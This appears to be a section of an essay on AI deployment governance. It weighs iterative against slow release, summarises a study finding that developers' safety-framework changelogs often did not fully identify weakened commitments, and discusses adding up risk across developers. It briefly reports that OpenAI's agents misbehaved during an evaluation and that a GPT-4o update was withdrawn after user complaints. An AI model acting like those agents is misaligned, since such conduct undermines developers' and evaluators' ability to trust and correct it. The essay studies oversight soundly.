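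Supporters of iterative deployment, which OpenAI has long defended, think developers should release models gradually and learn from how people use them. A laboratory test can't anticipate everything that millions of people will do with a chatbot. Small steps also limit the damage from each mistake and give schools, courts and employers time to adjust. If a developer improved its models in private for two years before releasing the result, the public would have to adapt to the whole change at once.

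Users' complaints quickly led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which supports part of this argument. But the smaller update before it stayed in place, so a developer that relies on the public to notice problems shouldn't assume that smaller steps are always safer.

The delay before a harm becomes visible matters too. Suppose the ten-step series has monthly releases, and the developer will stop as soon as it sees harm from the third successor, at 53%. If the harm shows within two weeks, the developer stops there, but if it takes six months, the ninth successor is already out, at 59%. With the same six-month delay and one release every three months, the developer would have reached only the fifth, at 55%. Releasing less often helps as long as the releases don't get bigger. If the developer put three changes into each one, it would reach 59% just as fast.

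Iterative deployment therefore works best when harm appears quickly, somebody is looking for it, and the developer can withdraw the model. A chatbot that gives worse answers about tax probably meets these conditions. But a gradual loss of people's confidence in their own judgement doesn't appear quickly, and a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model. In those cases, the argument is stronger for releasing models slowly and for comparing each one with a fixed reference as well as waiting for complaints.

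Researchers can learn some things about a model without a public release. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during an evaluation, before any customer was involved, and researchers learned a great deal from investigating the incident. If the main danger comes from models that companies use internally to build other models, the public can't discover it by using a chatbot. A waiting period gives the company's own staff and outside evaluators a chance to find it.

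### When the thresholds move

A re-testing trigger or a fixed limit gives little protection if the developer can keep rewriting it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied how safety frameworks change and how much a reader would learn about the changes from the developer's own announcement or changelog. He collected every public version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. He then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

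Zhu recorded whether each commitment was unchanged, stronger, weaker, gone, moved to another document or new. He counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a test result. He then checked whether the developer's account identified the change and its direction. If it mentioned only the general kind of commitment, or the commitment but not how it had changed, he classed the change as partially announced.

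The developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. The table's last column gives the share of material changes that those accounts did not fully identify.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
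| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

The accounts did not fully identify 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). They gave no indication of 118 (30% of all changes) and only partially announced the other 134. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

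Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Across all twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or moved 230 of the 306 commitments they materially changed. Developers' accounts of their revisions failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the "2x" and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

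The count doesn't prove that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. Developers also added 173 commitments, and one important addition could outweigh several small losses. Some weakening may be sensible, as Anthropic argued when it lengthened its testing interval. The coding is also open to question. Claude models did the first pass and the checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. The models often disagreed with him about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. However, results from two other Claude models that coded a sample of fifty commitments pointed in the same direction.

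Zhu suggests that people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual commitments that changed under each one. He doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything. He compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster, in which specialisation kept every part of the organisation from seeing how its small deviations added up. But that would not explain why developers report weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. A simpler reason may be that people like to announce what they have added.

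Anthropic's testing rules show how several revisions can combine. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six in 2024 and explained the change publicly. It removed the fourfold trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic didn't mention the trigger in its changelog entry for the rewrite, though the entry links to a separate summary. Anyone who compared each version only with the one before would have seen a modest adjustment in 2024 and a new system of reports in 2026.

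California already requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU Code asks for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. Zhu thinks developers should also have to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic partly does this by publishing a marked-up copy of most revisions, but it did not publish one for the 2026 rewrite, its largest. The marked-up copy of one small revision showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left out two.

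Even a perfect list of changes compares each version only with the one before it. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions, so a reader who wants to know how much it has changed since 2023 has to work through eight revisions. Zhu points out that an auditor who checks a company against its current policy accepts every earlier change. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each new version with the first.

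### Adding up risk across developers

Every rule described so far applies to one company at a time, but the public is exposed to the risks from all the companies together. For example, if a government accepts a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, five developers with independent yearly risks of 0.3% are each well below that limit, but their combined risk is about 1.5%.

No organisation appears to make this calculation for real developers. Anthropic discusses its competitors in its Risk Reports only when it relies on them to justify its own decisions, and it can't see their unpublished tests. The EU's AI Office is better placed to make it, because it receives safety reports from all the companies that follow the Code. But those companies assess their models separately, by methods they largely choose themselves.

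The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could help if the same organisation worked inside several companies. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. The evaluators' job is to check whether each company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models. To add up the risks, they would need a common way to measure them and permission to combine rival companies' confidential findings. They would also need to know how far the developers' risks are correlated.

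A total would be of limited use unless somebody could decide which of the five developers should reduce its risk, and by how much, when together they exceed the limit. Amodei notes that some agreements between competitors on pace would face legal obstacles and need government support. A regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry and give each developer a share. A new company could then enter only if the others reduced their risk or the total was already far enough below the limit.
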